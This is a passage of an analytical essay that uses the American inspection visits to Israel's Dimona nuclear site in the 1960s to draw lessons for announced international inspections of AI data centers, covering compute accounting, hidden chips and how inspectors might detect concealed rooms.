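# Lessons from the Dimona Visits for Announced Inspections of AI Data Centers

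## What inspectors would need to establish at an AI data center

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of processors that train and run artificial intelligence models. Since 2024, researchers have published several designs for international agreements to limit or monitor this work, and many of the designs would send inspectors to the sites. In an announced inspection, the host (the state whose site it is, together with the company or agency that runs it) knows the date and usually the route in advance. Governments tend to accept announced visits more readily than surprise ones, but the notice also gives the host time to prepare what inspectors will see. The eight visits that American scientists made to Israel's nuclear site at Dimona between 1961 and 1969 are a historical parallel.

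### What the site contains

AI chips are the unit that matters to inspectors. They are processors for the huge numbers of multiplications and additions that a model requires. Chips sit in racks, metal cabinets somewhat taller than a person, and a common current design holds 72 chips per rack. Racks stand in long rows in data halls, where switches and cables join them into a network fast enough for thousands of chips to work on one job. At the edge of the site, a substation lowers high-voltage electricity to a level the equipment can use. One rack of 72 chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, roughly what a hundred American homes use on average. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, so pumps circulate liquid past the chips to carry the heat to chillers or cooling towers.

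Equipment on this scale is hard to hide. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers monitoring computing resources the most straightforward way to verify limits on advanced AI because data centers and their power sources are visible physical infrastructure. It is harder to determine the workload of a group of chips, meaning the job they are running. A rack can train a new model one week and answer customers' questions the next, and it looks much the same doing either, so inspectors could not identify its workload by sight.

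Most proposals focus on training. A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, the chips run text through the model, measure how far off its predictions are, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat this an enormous number of times. The chips divide the work and exchange results as they go, which is why the network matters so much. Developers measure the total computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A chip that performed 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10²⁶, so developers spread the work over a large number of chips.

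Training the most capable AI systems takes months and a large share of a company's computing power, according to Belfield (2024) in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) define "large-scale" computing as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. They note that the leading developers were already close to hundreds of thousands of chips by early 2025.

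### The questions for inspectors

Baker and colleagues list some rules that an agreement could contain: tests of a model before its wide release, a halt to work on a model whose risks nobody can manage, public disclosure of every leading model, and limits on military models. Daley considers a narrower case, in which the United States and China would each announce all training runs above a certain size and carry out no unannounced ones. Checking these different rules involves much of the same work. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors first have to identify which models, data and code the chips handled.

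On the ground this comes down to three questions. Are the declared chips here? Are there others? What do they run?

Baker and colleagues turn such questions into a set of claims, based on a framework the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear material. The host declares its large collections of chips and how it uses them. If all the claims below are true, no large-scale use of AI chips has broken the rules.

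| Claim to verify | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The host describes its declared uses accurately | The chips run a different workload from the one in the declaration |
| The declared uses obey the rules | The declaration is honest, but the model lacked a required approval |
| The declared chips have no undeclared uses | The declaration leaves out part of the chips' working time |
| Known data centers contain no undeclared chips | Extra racks stand inside a site that the inspectors know about |
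| No undeclared site exists | The chips are in a building that nobody has reported |

Inspectors would need to verify each claim separately, because confirming one does not confirm another. They might check the serial number of every chip in a declaration and learn nothing about the chips the host left out. Baker and colleagues argue that a host set on cheating will choose whichever violation the inspectors are least likely to catch, so a regime is about as strong as its weakest check. However, they note that a host might also combine several violations, each too minor to notice.

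The framework covers much more than visits, but we can infer from it that an announced inspection of a declared site can provide evidence about the first four claims and almost none about the last, because even a flawless inspection of one data center doesn't show whether there is another elsewhere.

### An illustrative site

Imagine a declared site, one that the host has reported under an agreement, with 50,000 AI chips in about 700 racks. The site also holds 5,000 undeclared chips, in 70 racks that the host left out of its report. This site would be well below the largest in existence. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

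Let each chip perform 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. "Useful" leaves out the time that a chip spends waiting for data from its neighbors. Then:

- 5,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second = 5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second
- 10²⁶ operations ÷ 5 × 10¹⁸ per second = 2 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 231 days

Whether 231 days of hidden work is alarming depends on how capable a model 10²⁶ operations can produce. In 2024, Belfield described that number as the emerging threshold above which governments wanted to give a model extra scrutiny, and as larger than any training run up to then. Leading models have since come to need less computation to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. Some of those models advanced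 the frontier of AI capabilities. The 70 racks in the example hold only 9 percent of the site's chips, yet in 231 days they could perform more operations than Anthropic used to train any one of the models below that threshold.

This comparison calls for caution. Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, not all, and its strongest models may well have used more computation, as the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. Anthropic also believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A host without the same methods would get a weaker model from the same number of operations. The host would also need chips for the experiments that precede a big training run, and 5,000 chips busy with the run cannot do those at the same time.

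Still, inspectors' work gets harder as algorithms improve, because a given result takes fewer chips and a violation fits more easily into a small part of a building. Since June 2026, Anthropic has urged regulators to lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ operations, as 凤凰网 also reports. The 5,000 chips would reach that threshold in 23 days.

There are ten times as many declared chips as undeclared ones, so a tenth of the declared chips' time provides the same amount of computing. A host could therefore perform the same 10²⁶ operations over the same 231 days without extra racks, by leaving a tenth of the declared chips' working time out of its report. Even after inspectors have counted every chip on the site and found the count correct, they still have to find out what those chips were doing.

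The 5,000 chips also do not have to be at one site. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that developers may be able to split one large run among several sites of about that size. A host might get the chips from a large commercial supply. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom alone shipped roughly 800,000 of one type of AI chip in the third quarter of 2026, and 5,000 is well under one percent of that.

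### What researchers have proposed

Scher and Thiergart describe the simplest version of an inspection, in which inspectors visit the data centers, count the chips, and install cameras to make sure the chips stay there. They think governments could start on this immediately if hosts let the inspectors in. They would rather track chips from the factory onward than search for secret buildings, since few companies make the chips.

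Inspectors could establish what the chips run through "compute accounting". The data center keeps a register of its workloads, the inspectors find ways to check it, and the host then has to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. At the illustrative site, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 28 million of the roughly 278 million chip-hours that the declared chips have available in 231 days. A register with a ten percent error would be useless for this purpose, because the error would be about as large as the run itself.

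Researchers disagree about how soon anyone could do such accounting. Scher and Thiergart think that states could probably verify many agreements even if the need arose very soon, because physical access can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, judge that states cannot verify rules on data-center computations today but could after about five years of serious effort. Scher is also one of the Oxford report's many contributors, and the two views are closer than they sound, because the Oxford report assumes that spy agencies and armed forces use the chips for secret work and that the checks must protect those secrets. It therefore proposes special verification hardware in each data center, plus a separate data center that both sides have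 examined and trust, where they can run checks without exposing what they are checking. A host that gave inspectors more access would need less of this equipment. Few hosts will do so, so the Oxford estimate seems the safer one to plan around.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle work without the others. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors for quantities such as power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblowing, staff interviews and intelligence work. Baker and colleagues expect a determined state could get around the technical layers until much more research is done, but say the human layers need relatively little preparation.

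The most demanding text is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip introduced in 2022) outside a monitored facility, a limit that a single rack from the illustrative site would exceed. At the rate in the example, the 5,000 undeclared chips would cross the 10²² line in about half an hour and the 10²⁴ line in a little over two days, so a forbidden run could begin and end between two announced visits. Apparently to address this problem, the draft would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, and it provides for challenge inspections to help find any that states had not reported.

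*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of Uppsala University, draws on a database of 99 verification arrangements in 33 arms control treaties and recommends a new international inspectorate. The inspectorate would rely first on continuous monitoring, including of power grids and chip exports, and use on-site inspections as a backstop. An anomaly in the data would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, because states have been reluctant to accuse violators protected by a great power. The researchers also point out that the same cluster of AI chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Chemical weapons inspectors rarely face this difficulty, since finding a substance like sarin, which has no civilian use, is enough to establish a violation.

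### No inspection so far

As of early December 2026, there is no public report of an international inspection of an AI data center or of a trial run for one. A confidential trial may have taken place, but the literature suggests that none has. Belfield puts trial inspections in the fifth and last phase of building an international AI agency, Baker and colleagues list pilot programs among the field's remaining needs, and the Uppsala group writes of an AI treaty as something in the future.

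The two closest things to a pilot are narrower, and in both a company chose to cooperate and no state had to satisfy a rival. In safety evaluations with Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute has tested confidential computing, a chip feature that lets two parties run a calculation on data that neither reveals to the other. Anthropic has since announced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed outside evaluators with access to its internal systems.

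Diplomacy on AI has made a little progress. In September 2026 the United States proposed to China a system for alerting each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). In November the two countries' presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The blogger David (in Somerville), who surveyed the available tools but disclaims expertise, thinks that if governments went further and agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to shut data centers down and fall back on inspectors and satellites (2026, *Recent work on AI workload verification*).

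Evidence of what announced visits can miss has to come from other kinds of sites. American scientists toured the Israeli nuclear site at Dimona eight times, by arrangement with Israel, and never found the underground plant that separated plutonium for weapons. Declassified reports record what the visitors saw and what they concluded, so they can be used to trace how capable people reached the wrong conclusion.

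## The Dimona visits of 1961 to 1969 and how far they resemble a data-center inspection

When a nuclear reactor splits uranium atoms to produce heat, it also releases neutrons. Some of the remaining uranium absorbs them and turns into plutonium, which engineers can use to make the core of a nuclear weapon. This happens in every reactor with uranium fuel, including research reactors and power stations, so the reactor at Dimona did not by itself show what Israel wanted. The plutonium is useless for a weapon while it is in the used fuel, mixed with uranium and intensely radioactive waste. Extracting it takes a reprocessing plant (also called a separation plant), where operators behind thick shielding dissolve the fuel and separate the plutonium chemically. American officials therefore treated such a plant as the key evidence of Israel's intentions. In the summer of 1963 the director of the CIA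 told President Kennedy that if Israel was building a separation plant, this would suggest it had weapons in mind, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents.

### Eight visits

The visitors usually came in teams of three. Most worked for the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear program, or for one of its laboratories. The commission had regular inspectors who checked American-supplied reactors abroad, but it preferred not to send them to Dimona, because other governments might then suspect them of spying.

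The table sets each team's conclusion beside the state of the site as historians now describe it.

| Visit | Time on site | Main conclusion | What existed at Dimona by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1961 | Part of a Saturday, from about 11 a.m. | A research center, with nothing concealed | Reactor and most laboratories under construction |
| September 1962 | Brief and improvised | A peaceful research center | Reactor still under construction |
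| January 1964 | About 11 hours | Research was the present aim; a first weapon would take two or three years after a decision | Reactor running; underground reprocessing plant under construction |
| January 1965 | About 10½ hours | No near-term possibility of a weapons program at the site | Reactor at full design power; underground plant complete or nearly so |
| April 1966 | One day | No evidence that Israel was producing weapons material or meant to | Underground plant complete and starting to produce plutonium |
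| April 1967 | One day | No reprocessing plant in existence or under construction | Plant producing plutonium; first weapons about a month away |
| 1968 | A full day, as one visitor recalled | No evidence of weapons work | Plant operating; Israel had already assembled its first weapons |
| July 1969 | A full day, as the same visitor recalled | No evidence of weapons work | As in 1968 |

The historians Cohen and Burr count eight visits to Dimona in *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (2025), but they had counted nine teams in *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses* (2021). Eight fits the dated visits: one in 1961, one in 1962 and one in each year from 1964 to 1969.

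The teams grew more confident over time. The 1965 team did not have time to see every building, but its members agreed that they had seen enough to judge the state of the site, as Brown (1965), an Atomic Energy Commission official, told a congressional committee when he sent it their report. A year later, the one returning member thought the evidence for a peaceful purpose had become stronger. The 1966 team judged it possible but unlikely that the Israelis had deceived it, according to the commission's *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1966). The next team stated flatly, in a *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1967), that Dimona had no reprocessing plant, although the plant there had been producing plutonium for about a year.

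This growing confidence had some basis. Team members who returned could compare the site with the plans they had heard on earlier visits, and it had developed more or less as a research center would. But Israel had supplied those plans too, so the comparison only tested whether what it showed matched what it had said earlier, and a well-run deception would pass that test.

### The cover story

Manes Pratt, the director of Dimona, told the first visitors that Israel wanted nuclear power in the long run and needed practice. He said a committee had considered building two 70-megawatt power reactors, found them too expensive, and settled on a research reactor that would pose most of the same engineering problems. Staebler and Croach (1961) reported this account in *Visit to Israel by U.M. Staebler and J.W. Croach, Jr* and found the planned buildings consistent with it. Later teams heard versions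 of the same account.

The account also gave reasons for the features that might have aroused suspicion. The reactor would run on natural uranium, which suits plutonium production, because Israel wanted to rely on its own resources as far as possible. The site was secret because Arab states might boycott the suppliers or attack the construction work. Israel was interested in plutonium as a future reactor fuel.

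Pratt even told the visitors about a reprocessing plant, a small pilot one that would handle a kilogram of used fuel a day. Staebler and Croach compared that figure with the reactor's output. At its design power of 26 megawatts, the reactor would produce 26 megawatt-days of heat every day. A plant that took in one kilogram a day could keep up only if each kilogram had first yielded 26 megawatt-days, or 26,000 per tonne. They doubted that the fuel would last that long. In 1966 the Israelis gave their aim as at least 1,200 megawatt-days per tonne, and at that level:

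- 26 megawatt-days per day ÷ 1.2 megawatt-days per kilogram ≈ 22 kilograms of used fuel per day
- 1 kilogram ÷ 22 kilograms ≈ 5 percent

The pilot plant could therefore have handled about a twentieth of the fuel from a reactor at full power, and it looked like a training facility. The Israelis said in 1962 that they had no plans for reprocessing, in 1964 that cost had delayed the pilot plant, and in 1966 and 1967 that they would not build one. According to the National Security Archive, historians still don't know whether the talk of a pilot plant was a deliberate diversion. Whatever the intention, it gave each team a harmless kind of reprocessing plant to look for and a specific room where the team could confirm that the plant was missing.

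The used fuel was supposed to go back to France, which had supplied it. The French foreign minister assured Kennedy of this in the spring of 1963, and Prime Minister Levi Eshkol did the same that August. If France took the fuel, Israel would have nothing to reprocess. In 1965 Pratt said only that the fuel would probably go to France, and in 1966 the Israelis said they wanted the French to collect a first batch as soon as possible. The 1967 team found 9.58 tonnes of used fuel still in the storage pool, which it estimated contained about 5.1 kilograms of plutonium, and asked again whether an American could watch the shipment. Cohen and Burr write that Israel never sent any of the fuel back.

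By 1965 the United States and Israel were studying a joint project to desalt seawater with a different type of reactor, and the staff at Dimona complained that this had left them without a purpose. The workshop that made fuel had closed for at least a year. Nobody had approved a research budget, and Pratt talked of having to shut the reactor down. Cohen and Burr think the slowdown was real but that Israel used it to support the cover story. Visitors who hear the director of a secret site complain about money are likely to think he is being candid.

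### What Israel had built

Dimona was a weapons project from the start. Francis Perrin, who headed France's atomic energy commission from 1951 to 1970, acknowledged this to the London *Sunday Times* in 1986. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020), the French company Saint-Gobain supplied a large reprocessing plant under a contract separate from the official agreement between the French and Israeli governments, and continued the work after President de Gaulle ended the French state's part in 1960.

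The plant occupied six underground stories. Cohen and Burr write that it was completed no later than 1965 and that the first weapons-grade plutonium was produced in 1966. Israel then reprocessed the reactor's fuel every six months. In September 1963, a few weeks after agreeing to the visits, Eshkol told senior cabinet colleagues he feared the Americans would discover the plant while it was under construction.

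The April 1967 visit shows how far the inspectors' knowledge had fallen behind Israel's program. The team left Israel on April 24. About a month later, as war with Egypt approached, Israeli engineers assembled two or three nuclear devices at another site, with plutonium cores made at Dimona. Israel planned to explode one as a demonstration if the country's existence was in danger. No outsider knew of this at the time, and it became public only in 2017.

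### The assumption behind every visit

American officials worried about a reprocessing plant, but they assumed that Israel had not yet decided to build one and would need about two years to do so once it had. The 1964 team estimated that a first device would take two or three years. In October 1964, when Eshkol asked to postpone the next visit for more than a year, the State Department, the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission assessed what Israel could do in the meantime. They concluded that a plant started just after the January 1964 visit could be operating by January 1966. Over the same two years, the reactor could produce 6 to 12 kilograms of plutonium, enough for up to two test devices.

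The 1965 team thought that Israel might fit a small plant into an existing building within perhaps two years. It therefore recommended visits at least once a year, which should catch such a plant half finished, and advised its successors to look for signs of construction. The 1967 team shortened the estimate to 12 to 18 months and called visits every six months desirable.

All of these estimates measured time from a future decision, but Israel had already made that decision in the 1950s, when it planned the site. The teams were watching for a change in the program and could not see one because the program had been military all along. They also lacked a true starting point for comparison, because construction of the underground plant was already under way by the January 1964 visit, which provided the baseline for later visits.

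The assumption also distorted the work of people who never went to Dimona. In *Implications of the 1965 Dimona Inspection Findings*, Hughes (1965), who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, took it as fact that Israel had no plant for extracting plutonium. That seemed to rule out a weapons program, but he recognized that the site cost too much for a research center or a bluff, and that Israel had bought far more uranium than research required. He suggested that Israel might have concluded that Dimona could never support a useful arsenal, or that France might have agreed to supply warheads. His reasoning was careful, but the odd facts he listed all fit a weapons program.

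Washington had reasons to doubt the premise. A US intelligence report of December 1960 had stated that the project included a separation plant, and at a meeting before the 1965 visit, officials raised the possibility of concealment. The 1966 team was satisfied with Dimona but worried about other sites, and it urged the intelligence agencies to keep watching all of Israel for a hidden reactor or chemical plant.

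### How reliable the sources are

The teams' reports are the best evidence of what the visitors did. The teams wrote them within weeks, for officials who wanted the facts, and included unflattering details, such as the discussions they had to cut short in 1965. The reports are much weaker evidence of what was at Dimona, because most of the information in them came through the host. The public record is also incomplete, since the full 1967 report remains classified and only a preliminary version is available.

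Most of what is known about the underground plant comes from Mordechai Vanunu, a former Dimona technician who told his story to the *Sunday Times* in 1986. He supplied about sixty photographs taken inside the site, some of the reprocessing plant. Perrin's confirmation greatly strengthens this account, since he had directed the French side and had little to gain by inventing it. But Vanunu saw the plant years after the American visits had ended. The dates of completion and first production come from French sources, chiefly an early 1980s book on the project by the journalist Pierre Péan, and could be off by some months. Israel has never confirmed or denied any of this.

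Seymour Hersh's book *The Samson Option* (1991) gives the most vivid details, including a false control room and elevators that workers bricked over before each visit. Hersh relied partly on anonymous Israelis, so readers cannot check those claims. But Marvin Miller, who helped interview one of the visitors in 1994, said that French, Israeli and American sources had confirmed the effort to deceive the teams, including the control room. A large deception seems well established, and Hersh's details seem probable.

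Documents place Edwin Kintner, a nuclear engineer, on the last two teams to visit Dimona. In *Phone Interview with Edwin Kintner* (1994), Cohen and Miller told him that the reprocessing plant had been running underneath him. "Bullshit," he replied. He recalled going over the site "with a fine tooth comb" and found it hard to accept that Israel had fooled his team so badly. A reprocessing plant needs heavy shielding, tanks, stores of chemicals and shafts to the surface, and the CIA had photographed the site from above for years without, as far as he knew, seeing one being built. He thought Israel might have separated the plutonium somewhere else.

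Kintner's argument shows why a competent engineer could leave Dimona satisfied, but photographs of the plant and the account of the Frenchman who oversaw the project outweigh it. Documents also show that Kintner's memory of the visits was poor. He wrongly believed that no one had visited before his two trips. He remembered a team of five or six when there were three, and he placed a colleague on the 1969 trip who had not gone. He recalled measuring radioactive waste with a Geiger counter, although in 1967 the Israelis had refused a request to take samples, saying that the original agreement ruled out instruments and sampling.

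Kintner recalled that on his second trip the Israelis showed the team a film of used fuel on its way to a French ship, and he said the CIA confirmed that such a ship had delivered its cargo to France. This contradicts Cohen and Burr's statement that no fuel ever went back. The ship may have carried something else, Kintner may have misremembered the CIA's answer, or the historians' statement may be too sweeping. The reprocessing plant existed whichever explanation is right.

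### From the reactor to the data center

Any lesson from Dimona for data centers is an inference from a single nuclear case, and some differences between the two kinds of site strengthen that inference while others weaken it.

A data center is harder to inspect in some ways. Nuclear work leaves physical traces. The Dimona teams could estimate the plutonium in the storage pool from the reactor's history, and they could see the blue glow that used fuel gives off in water. Reprocessing contaminates surfaces and produces long-lived radioactive waste, so inspectors with the right samples can detect it long afterward. But once a computing job has finished and the operator has erased its files and records, the chips are physically much as they were before. A trained model is also easier to move than plutonium, a dangerous metal that has to be stored somewhere, because the host can copy the model's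 file to another country.

Timing is also a bigger problem at a data center than it was at Dimona, where annual visits were at least a logical response to a plant that would take two years to build. An operator can replace one workload with another in minutes, so no schedule of announced visits could catch the change in progress. With annual visits, the host of the illustrative site could start its hidden 231-day run after one inspection and finish it four months before the next.

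A data center also has no equivalent of Dimona's reprocessing plant. Israel could not get plutonium without that plant, so finding it would have answered the inspectors' question. Because the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work, a host that misuses declared chips has no separate facility to hide. Dimona is therefore a close parallel for undeclared chips inside a known site and a looser one for false descriptions of a workload. The nearest likeness to such false descriptions is the misleading account of how Israel ran its reactor.

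Other differences favor the inspectors. Because few companies make AI chips, inspectors could use their sales records to estimate how many chips they should expect to find in a country. The 70 undeclared racks would draw more than 7 megawatts. A host could put those racks underground, as Israel did with its plant, but it would still have to bring in the power and get rid of the heat.

Chips are also easy to count, but the Dimona record suggests caution about how much a count can prove. In 1966 the team compared the 40.96 tonnes of uranium recorded as arriving at the site with the 40.98 tonnes it could account for, and concluded that Israel had diverted none. But the comparison covered only the uranium that Israel had recorded. The team knew that Israel had bought another 80 to 100 tonnes from Argentina, which nobody at Dimona claimed to know anything about, and it noted that such material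 could pass through the reactor undetected between visits. Even a perfect count of declared chips would likewise miss any undeclared ones.

The political setting would probably differ as well. Israel was a friendly country that received the Americans as guests, and Washington hoped to use their findings to reassure Egypt. Inspectors from a rival power would arrive with more suspicion and, if a treaty backed them, with firmer rights. They could still make the mistake that did the most damage at Dimona, deciding in advance what a violation would require and then looking for that. An inspectorate might assume that a dangerous training run needs a new building or 50,000 chips. That assumption could be sound at first but wrong a few years later, as training becomes more efficient.

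## Checking that the whole site has been shown

In January 1964 three American scientists spent more than eleven hours at Dimona and left much of it unseen. The U.S. Inspection Team's *Report of Visit to Israeli Atomic Energy Installations* (1964) says they did not enter about ten warehouses and garages, the medical center, the laundry, the service building that supplied steam and electricity, or a hostel that also housed theoretical physicists and a small computer. They reached the building for making reactor fuel at about seven in the evening. It had no electricity yet, so they examined its furnaces and lathes by flashlight and thought they had probably missed a significant part of the building.

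The Israelis showed the visitors the concrete cell meant for the small reprocessing plant that Israel had once announced. The cell was behind steel doors about 15 feet high, and boxes and crates filled it as far as the visitors could see. The Israelis said they had put off the plant indefinitely and were using the space for storage. The crates were consistent with that explanation, but they also blocked the view of the far end of the room.

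Elsewhere, in a section where chemists were developing reprocessing methods, the team came across an area about 50 feet square with a 20-foot ceiling. When the visitors asked what it would be used for now that there would be no reprocessing plant, the Israeli showing it seemed surprised. The team supposed that not everyone on the site had heard about the decision. With hindsight, a simpler explanation is that work on a plant was going ahead, although the team could still have been right about this person.

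The 1965 team looked quickly through the laundry, the service building and the medical center, according to the report Brown sent to Congress. It did not visit several laboratory wings, a room equipped for turning plutonium compounds into metal, or the reprocessing cell, which by then supposedly held ventilation filters. No team had ever examined the workshop area, and the 1965 team advised its successors to tour it briefly. The team also noticed new construction beside the waste plant, with unfinished footings that did not seem meant for heavy shielding walls.

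### The plant under the building

Seymour Hersh's account, which Cohen and Miller read aloud to Edwin Kintner in 1994, puts the real reprocessing plant where inspectors might not have found it even if they had toured the buildings they missed. Hersh describes a plain, windowless two-story building, 80 by 200 feet, a few hundred feet from the reactor. It held a canteen, showers, offices, storage space and an air filtration plant. He writes that the reprocessing plant was underneath, on six levels that went down 80 feet, and that the elevators were bricked over during visits. He adds that Floyd Culler, the chemical engineer who led three of the later teams, noted freshly plastered and painted walls. Kintner, who never accepted that the plant was there, did not remember anything like this.

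The plant's location is better supported than the bricked-over elevators, which only Hersh reports. Miller told Kintner that a drawing of the site, published with Vanunu's story, also showed the plant under an innocuous building about 100 yards from the reactor.

The 1964 and 1965 teams both described a building next to the reactor that contained the site's air filters and the unused reprocessing cell. If this was the building in Hersh's account, the Americans walked directly above the plant. The filters make the match plausible, but the teams' reports don't prove it.

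More time would have let the visitors into the warehouses, but it would not necessarily have led them to a plant with no visible entrance. Kintner recalled that when his team found a warehouse locked, the director sent someone for the key. Such cooperation is reassuring, but visitors can ask to open only the doors they find. In 1964, the U.S. Inspection Team warned that even after two full days, nobody should assume that three visitors without police powers could detect "skillfully concealed facilities."

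### Where undeclared racks could stand

This suggests that a host could hide AI chips at a data center in similar ways. The 70 undeclared racks at the illustrative site would need only about 210 square meters if each takes three square meters, including its share of the aisle. That is a seventh of one floor of the building that Hersh describes. The racks' power and cooling equipment would take up more space.

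In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker, later the lead researcher on the six-layer proposal, considered where a host might hide undeclared chips. They might be in plain sight among declared ones, in areas that supposedly hold no chips, or in secret rooms, and the host might move them during the inspection. At a commercial site, the hiding places outside the declared halls would probably look like those in the table.

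| Where the racks stand | What the host must keep consistent | What would expose them |
|---|---|---|
| Behind a partition in a declared hall | Drawings, room dimensions, and the cables and pipes that cross the wall | A hall that is shorter inside than outside, or pipes that run into a blank wall |
| In a later construction phase, supposedly unfinished | Permits, contractors' schedules, deliveries and the state of the outdoor equipment | Chillers or transformers running beside a hall that should be empty |
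| In another tenant's closed area | The lease, the tenant's stated business and its use of electricity | Far more power and cooling than that business needs |
| In a nearby building on the same substation | The utility's records of who takes the power, and the building's stated purpose | A cable from the substation that serves no declared load, or a trench between the buildings |

A partition is probably the easiest of these to find, because inspectors can measure both sides of it. A tenant's area is harder to check, since the host has a legitimate reason to refuse entry. Inspectors may also have no legal right to enter the building next door if the agreement defines the site by its fence, even when both buildings draw on the same substation.

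### Plans and visits during construction

International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors guard against hidden rooms through design information verification. A nuclear operator gives the agency the design of its plant, and inspectors check that it is correct and complete by comparing the drawings with the building. They pay most attention to the places and process steps that matter most for weapons. Some visits take place during construction, when inspectors can still see into walls and floors. Inspectors keep checking after construction because operators modify their plants.

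For a long time, inspectors relied mainly on blueprints, their eyes and simple hand-held tools to check that they had been shown a whole site. Laser scanners now let them record a space in three dimensions. At Onkalo, Finland's underground repository for used nuclear fuel, inspectors have scanned newly excavated stretches of tunnel since 2014. They add each scan to a model of the whole repository, then scan again later to look for changes.

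Baker and colleagues suggest similar checks for data centers, to make sure that builders leave no hidden room for an undeclared cluster of chips. They class these checks as supplementary methods, which they consider too limited or too easy to evade to rely on alone. That seems right, because inspectors who have verified a floor plan still have to find out what is in the rooms.

American officials had a similar idea in 1963, when they were pressing Israel for access to Dimona. In a State Department memorandum, Little (1963, in *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*) called a visit before the reactor started up "essential," because scientists could examine its structure in more detail before radiation put parts of it out of reach. Little also asked for access to every area of the site and to any related plant elsewhere, and for enough time for a thorough examination. In August, Kennedy (1963, in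 the same collection) asked Prime Minister Eshkol to time the visit for the loading of the reactor's core, before radiation hazards developed inside.

Eshkol had just agreed to visits and had suggested that the first take place before the reactor started. According to the National Security Archive, his agreement followed seven weeks of tense consultations. The reactor started on December 26, 1963, three weeks before the Americans landed. They learned over dinner at the director's house, the night before they saw the site, that it was running. None of them remarked on this, and they concluded that the start-up had not significantly impaired the inspection.

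The missed date probably made little difference to the search for a reprocessing plant. The officials correctly saw that some things are visible only before a facility starts up, but they applied this to the reactor, which American visitors had already seen under construction. They needed to see the ground under the other buildings before anyone covered it.

The important times to inspect a data center are when builders pour the floor over buried pipes and cables, when they close the walls, and when they hand over each new hall. Inspectors could then record every duct and opening, including spare ones left for later expansion. Builders could also make data centers easier to inspect, for example by running cables overhead in plain view and giving each hall few entrances. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA issues design guidelines for nuclear plants with the same aim.

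None of this helps with walls that are already closed. Most of the first sites covered by an agreement would presumably be in use before it took effect, so inspectors would have to survey those buildings as they stand.

### Measuring rooms and following pipes

The survey could start with floor area. Inspectors would measure the outside of a building and every room inside, allow for wall thickness, and check whether the figures agree. In a hall 30 meters wide, a false wall 7 meters from the end would enclose the 210 square meters that the undeclared racks need. A hand-held laser would easily detect a 7-meter difference, provided the inspectors took their own measurements instead of copying them from the host's drawings.

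The Dimona visitors had little to measure the site against. In 1964 the director, Manes Pratt, had a large map of the site on his wall. He would not give them a copy, but he did not object when one of them carefully drew it by hand. Such a sketch helps the next team find the same buildings again, but it cannot reveal that a room is too short. Comparing dimensions also fails when the hidden space is below ground, because the floor above can measure exactly right. Inspectors would have to account for stairwells, elevator shafts, air intakes and anything else that runs downward.

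Cables and pipes can lead inspectors to rooms missing from the drawings. At 400 volts, a common supply voltage inside buildings, the 70 racks need about 10,000 amperes to draw their 7 megawatts, far more than one ordinary cable can carry. Removing the heat takes about 170 liters of water a second if the water warms by 10 degrees Celsius. At normal flow speeds, that requires a supply pipe and a return pipe, each about a third of a meter across. Inspectors could start at the substation and the cooling plant and follow every large branch until it reached equipment on the host's list. They would want an explanation for any branch that disappeared into a floor or wall.

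It is important for inspectors to walk the route that power takes through a site. The 1964 team recorded the size of Dimona's two main transformers and noted that one was a spare. Those figures showed the most power the site could take from the grid, but not which rooms it went to.

Satellite images cover the parts of the site that inspectors cannot reach on foot, and archived images show the site at earlier dates. Inspectors can use them to check when each building went up, whether the host's drawings include every building, and whether a supposedly unfinished phase already has working coolers on its roof. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* notes that buildings that give off heat also stand out in infrared images, or in winter because snow does not settle on their roofs. Heat would tell inspectors little about a declared hall, which is warm anyway, but it could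 be revealing in a hall said to be empty or in a warehouse next door.

Images are most useful while an excavation is still open. Hersh writes that by 1960 CIA photo interpreters had concluded that Israel was digging for a reprocessing plant, and had tried to measure how much earth it removed. Culler told him that no one had passed this on to the inspectors and that someone should have. If the story is true, the teams went to Dimona without the best clue to the underground plant, although it existed before the first visit.

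### Choosing racks and rooms at random

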